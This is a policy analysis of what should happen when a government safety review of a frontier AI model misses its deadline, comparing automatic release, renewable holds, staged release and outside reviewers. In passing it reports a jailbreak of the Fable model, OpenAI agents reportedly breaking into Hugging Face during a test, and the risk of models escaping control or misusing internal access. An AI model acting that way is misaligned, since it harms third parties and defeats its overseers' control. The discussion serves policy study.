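This proposal would limit officials' power as well as speed up reviews. An official who can delay a release indefinitely can bargain with the company without making a decision that a court could examine. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that these could eventually restrict free speech. Automatic approval would let the company refuse the bargain and wait for the deadline.

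When the Commerce Department let Anthropic's models return in June, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard is too vague for a company to plan for. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile.

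OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a simpler default on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a period set by law. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

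Under OpenAI's proposal, as under the executive order, the government would have no approval to give. If CAISI missed its deadline, the public would lose the evaluation's findings, which the developer would otherwise have to publish along with its response. The proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a company that wanted government customers might let CAISI finish even after the deadline.

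### The case for requiring a decision

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants the government to vet frontier models before release, as it does medicines and nuclear technology. Under his proposal in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a model that failed the review could not go on sale.

Like De Mooy, Sexton dislikes improvised decisions. The June action against Fable came after another company found a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, yet the government treated it very differently. Sexton therefore wants decisions to be as transparent as practicable, time-limited and reversible where possible. But the memo does not specify what should happen if reviewers fail to reach a decision.

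Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, criticizes OpenAI's answer to that question in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal. Khan objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A busy month at CAISI would be enough to let an unexamined model onto the market. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension, or enough funding for CAISI to keep up. The developer would still be liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

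Anthropic takes almost the opposite approach to OpenAI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its head, Dario Amodei, says he wants rules modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) sets out several ways to do this. Under one, a developer would break the rules if its independent evaluator had too little time for a thorough evaluation. An agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem.

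Under that rule a shortage of time would hurt the developer, giving it good reason to book an evaluator early. But the rule could also hurt a careful developer when every qualified evaluator was busy. Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, and each may favour the version it could most easily meet.

De Mooy and Sexton disagree less than they first appear to. De Mooy would let officials delay a release to gather evidence if they gave reasons, and Sexton would limit how long a decision to block could last. Their remaining disagreement is over who should bear the risk when officials do nothing.

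### When waiting is worth it

Release by default makes sense only if the harm that the rest of the review would be expected to prevent is smaller than the cost of waiting for it:

q × H < C

Here q is the chance that the unfinished part of the review would find a fault serious enough to block release, H is the harm that blocking the model would prevent, and C is the loss from waiting.

Suppose reviewers need 20 more days, each day of delay costs $10 million, and a blocking fault would lead to $10 billion of harm. Waiting costs $200 million, which is 2% of the harm, so release by default is better only if q is below 2%. In the earlier example of an overloaded reviewer, one model in 20 was faulty and a full review caught 80% of the faults, so q for an unread model was 4%. Finishing the review would then prevent $400 million of expected harm, twice the cost of waiting.

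The result depends heavily on the length of the wait and the size of the harm. The break-even chance would fall to 0.5% if reviewers needed five more days and rise to 10% if they needed 100. For a harm of $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, a 20-day wait would be worthwhile only if the chance of finding a blocking fault exceeded 20%.

The harm must also be one that blocking this model would prevent. Holding back one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a competitor's, as Sexton's comparison of Fable and GPT-5.5 suggests they sometimes could. But the rule treats a small chance of disaster the same as a certain loss of the same average size, and lawmakers may reasonably want more caution when the harm includes deaths.

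### What delay costs

A developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of what delay costs the public. Customers who cannot buy the new model can often use an older one or a competitor's, so some of that revenue is only postponed or goes to another company. But the public may lose benefits that never appear in the developer's accounts, for example if the model would have found security flaws before attackers did. The cost to the public could be well above or below $10 million a day.

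The June suspension provides some evidence. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how it would affect Anthropic's plan to go public. The median forecast barely moved, from 20 to 15 December 2026, but the chance of an offering before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to about 78%. In the forecast, the suspension mainly made a very long delay more likely. Anthropic went public on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

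These figures concern investors rather than users, and they come from a case in which the government took away models people were already using. Universities, health systems and banks build services on frontier models, and De Mooy notes that Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. Delaying a new model does less harm of this kind because no customers depend on it yet.

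Companies may tolerate a short delay if they know when it will end. A month before the executive order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggested that developers might volunteer for two or three weeks of testing, partly to avoid blame for cyberattacks that a new model made possible. If uncertainty harms companies more than delay does, much of the benefit of a deadline comes from giving them a date, and a short extension with a fixed end would preserve most of it.

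### What an unfinished review suggests

A review may be unfinished because nobody had time to start it, or because reviewers found a strange result and are still trying to explain it. Automatic approval would allow release in either case, although the second is much more worrying.

Suppose developers submit 100 models over several years, and a full review would find a blocking fault in four of them. Reviewers finish 90% of the other 96 by the 30-day deadline, but only one of the four faulty ones, because suspicious results call for more tests. About ten sound models and three faulty ones are then still under review. A missed deadline therefore raises the chance that a full review would find a blocking fault from 4% to about 24%.

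If reviewers were too busy to open the file, the missed deadline is no evidence about the model, and the chance stays at 4%. A half-finished review can therefore be a better reason to wait than one that has not begun. To tell the cases apart, reviewers would have to record which tests they had run and what they could not explain. An overloaded office might describe every late case as suspicious, so someone else should check those records.

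When tests are weak, a regulator's silence is weaker evidence of safety, and extra review time is less useful. Khan points out that experts have no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape its developer's control, or how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. A reviewer who finds no problem in these areas has not shown that the model is safe. But another 20 days with the same tests would probably not reveal a fault either, which lowers q even if the danger is great.

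Companies could also advertise that their models had completed the 30-day review, as De Mooy expects them to under the voluntary system. Outsiders would have little to check this claim against, because the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. A law with automatic release should at least require the developer to disclose that the review was unfinished.

### Whether a release can be undone

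A *hosted* model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can cut users off within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos late on 12 June, the day the Commerce Department restricted them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but these included people in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone.

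A developer can instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, and no government order can retrieve every copy. Khan adds that the developer cannot observe what happens to a downloadable model, so officials might not learn that something had gone wrong.

This difference changes the break-even chance. If switching off a hosted model after the first signs of trouble would prevent three-quarters of the $10 billion of harm, blocking it beforehand would avoid only the other $2.5 billion. A 20-day wait would then be worthwhile only if q exceeded 8%. For a downloadable model, the threshold would still be 2%.

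| Why the review is unfinished | Chance of finding a blocking fault | Hosted model (break-even 8%) | Downloadable model (break-even 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers were too busy to start | 4% | Release | Wait |
| Reviewers are studying an unexplained result | 24% | Wait | Wait |

On these invented but plausible figures, automatic release is the better default in only one of the four cases.

Switching off a hosted model is also an imperfect remedy. By then, an attacker may already have broken into a bank or obtained instructions for a weapon using the model, and another company may have trained its own model on the hosted model's answers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally cover later models that the same developer trained on those answers, but it would not generally bind an unrelated company that did the same.

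Few laws require developers to prepare for a shutdown. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required them to be able to shut a model down fully. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and international rules, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

A developer can also make a hosted model downloadable by later publishing its weights. The FRONTIER Act lists this as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A law with automatic release could similarly require the regulator to make an actual decision before a developer publishes the weights of a hosted model that was released by default.

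### Whether the government could still act

De Mooy's default relies on a legal power that officials can use once time runs out. Ball and Frazier considered three statutes that might give the government power to compel testing. They quickly dismissed two, on emergency economic powers and on communications. The third, the Defense Production Act, lets the president collect information about industry and direct companies to prioritise defence contracts, but forcing a company to hand over a model for testing does not fit neatly under either power.

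Ball and Frazier asked whether the government could make companies submit to a review, not whether it could restrict a model afterwards. Five weeks later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose such a restriction. The controls worked quickly, but two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress were unsure of the grounds for using them. On 18 June they asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluation and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

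The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a clearer power to order restrictions on models. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. In the example above, obeying the order would cost at least that much, so the threat of prosecution for wilful violations might deter the company more.

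But this power would not cover most late reviews. Even a provisional order requires the Secretary to conclude preliminarily that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. On day 30 of an unfinished review, officials may have only an odd test result and a list of questions. The FDA had the same problem before 1962, when it could stop a drug for missing evidence only before the deadline. De Mooy's proposal would work much better if Congress also let officials briefly restrict a model because a specified test was incomplete.

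### Other ways to respond to a missed deadline

Lawmakers could choose several responses that fall between automatic release and an indefinite wait.

| Response | Delay | Safety | Overload | Political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | None after the deadline | Poor for hard cases and downloadable models | Unread models reach the public | Officials cannot stall, but can help a favoured company by doing nothing |
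| A hold that lapses unless a named official renews it with reasons | Short, unless renewed | Good for hard cases, if the official acts | The official may renew holds as a matter of routine | Others can compare and challenge the reasons |
| Escalation to a more senior official | Short, if that official also has a deadline | Depends on the technical advice | The official can move staff, but may face a queue too | High, because a political appointee decides |
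| Staged release | Some users get the model at once | Limits early harm from a hosted model | Reviewers gain time | Officials may choose who gets early access |
| Fee refund | The developer keeps waiting | Keeps unreviewed models off the market | Takes money from the reviewer | Officials can still stall |
| An outside reviewer | Short, if the work starts early | Depends on skill and independence | Adds capacity, if qualified people exist | Weaker White House control, but more influence for industry |

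#### A hold that lapses

The FRONTIER Act's final orders offer a starting point for a hold that expires by default. Each order ends after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and it can cover only particular users or uses. An official worried about one hacking feature could restrict that feature and let the rest of the model go on sale.

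A 90-day hold is too long for an ordinary late review, since at $10 million a day it would cost $900 million. Ten-day holds would fit better. If the review was unfinished on day 30, a hold would start automatically and end on day 40 unless renewed. To renew it, a named official would have to explain which test was incomplete, its results so far and how many more days it needed. The regulator would reconsider the break-even question at each renewal, using newer information.

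If the official did nothing, a hosted model could go on sale. This is still automatic release, but an unreviewed model would get through only after two separate failures. For downloadable weights, the law could require an explicit decision instead.

A named official could also renew every hold with the same few sentences, much as California's workers' compensation board used holding orders to give itself more time. To prevent this, Congress could require a judge's approval after the second or third renewal. Anthropic suggests a similar check for urgent restrictions, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

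Requiring reasons would also discourage officials from favouring or punishing particular companies. Officials can punish a company by doing nothing if the wait is indefinite, or favour it by letting its deadline pass if release is automatic, as the Interior Department has let casino agreements take effect without signing them. Published reasons would make it easier to see whether officials had treated two similar models alike.

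#### Escalation and staged release

Escalation would send a late review to a more senior official. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official, and wants the White House to help with staff and expertise. A senior official could borrow specialists from other agencies within days, but may know little about the model and is more exposed to lobbying by its developer or competitors. The law would also need another default in case the senior official missed a deadline.

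Under staged release, the users with the greatest need get the model first. Sexton would start with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, who could use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Making everyone else wait then does less harm, and the early stages can reveal problems while there are few users. If the regulator missed its deadline, a hosted model could move up one stage, to a larger group of customers, rather than straight to the public.

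Officials or developers who choose the first users have a valuable favour to hand out. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access under the voluntary system and found no published criteria for getting it. Researchers and smaller firms have little power to negotiate access. Staged release would be fairer if the law set the criteria and let excluded organisations appeal.

#### Refunds and outside reviewers

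A fee refund would barely compensate an AI developer for a late decision. If each day of delay costs $10 million, a refund the size of the EPA's $37,000 fee for reviewing a new chemical would cover about five minutes.

Outside reviewers could also help. Sexton thinks private verifiers might be less exposed to White House pressure but would have more trouble getting classified information. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. An outside reviewer should start at the same time as the government, because a reviewer who first sees the model on day 31 may need another month.

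Khan doubts that a private system is necessary. Outsourcing makes sense when the government has too many assessments to handle, but only about five companies develop frontier models. Government reviewers could be quicker to set up and more independent. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private review may become reasonable as the number of models grows. That number could grow quickly, since one company may release several versions in a few months. The law would also have to settle whether the clock restarts when a developer changes a model during its review.

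More money for CAISI might prevent more missed deadlines than any of these rules. Sexton wants to raise its budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. In the example, delaying a single model by nine days costs more than the extra $85 million. But Khan warns that the main shortages are of experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and of secure computers for classified work. Hiring the experts would take longer than getting the money approved by Congress.

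### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can still use a model internally when its release is blocked. The executive order ties its review to an outside release, so a model that never leaves the company may never be reviewed. The developer could still use that model to write software or help design the next one.

Using a model internally can harm outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so no rule on public release would have stopped them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping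 a model internal does not make it safe.

A longer review could make internal use more important, because the developer could use the model while outside researchers and defenders waited for it. Under the break-even rule, holding back a release avoids only the harm that outside users would cause or suffer. If the main danger is that a model will misuse its access to the developer's own computers, the default on day 30 makes little difference.

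Several proposals would cover these models without depending on an application for release, so reviewers could examine a model while its developer was already using it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could restrict a model's development and internal use. Anthropic would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than those they offer to customers. OpenAI would require periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal systems.
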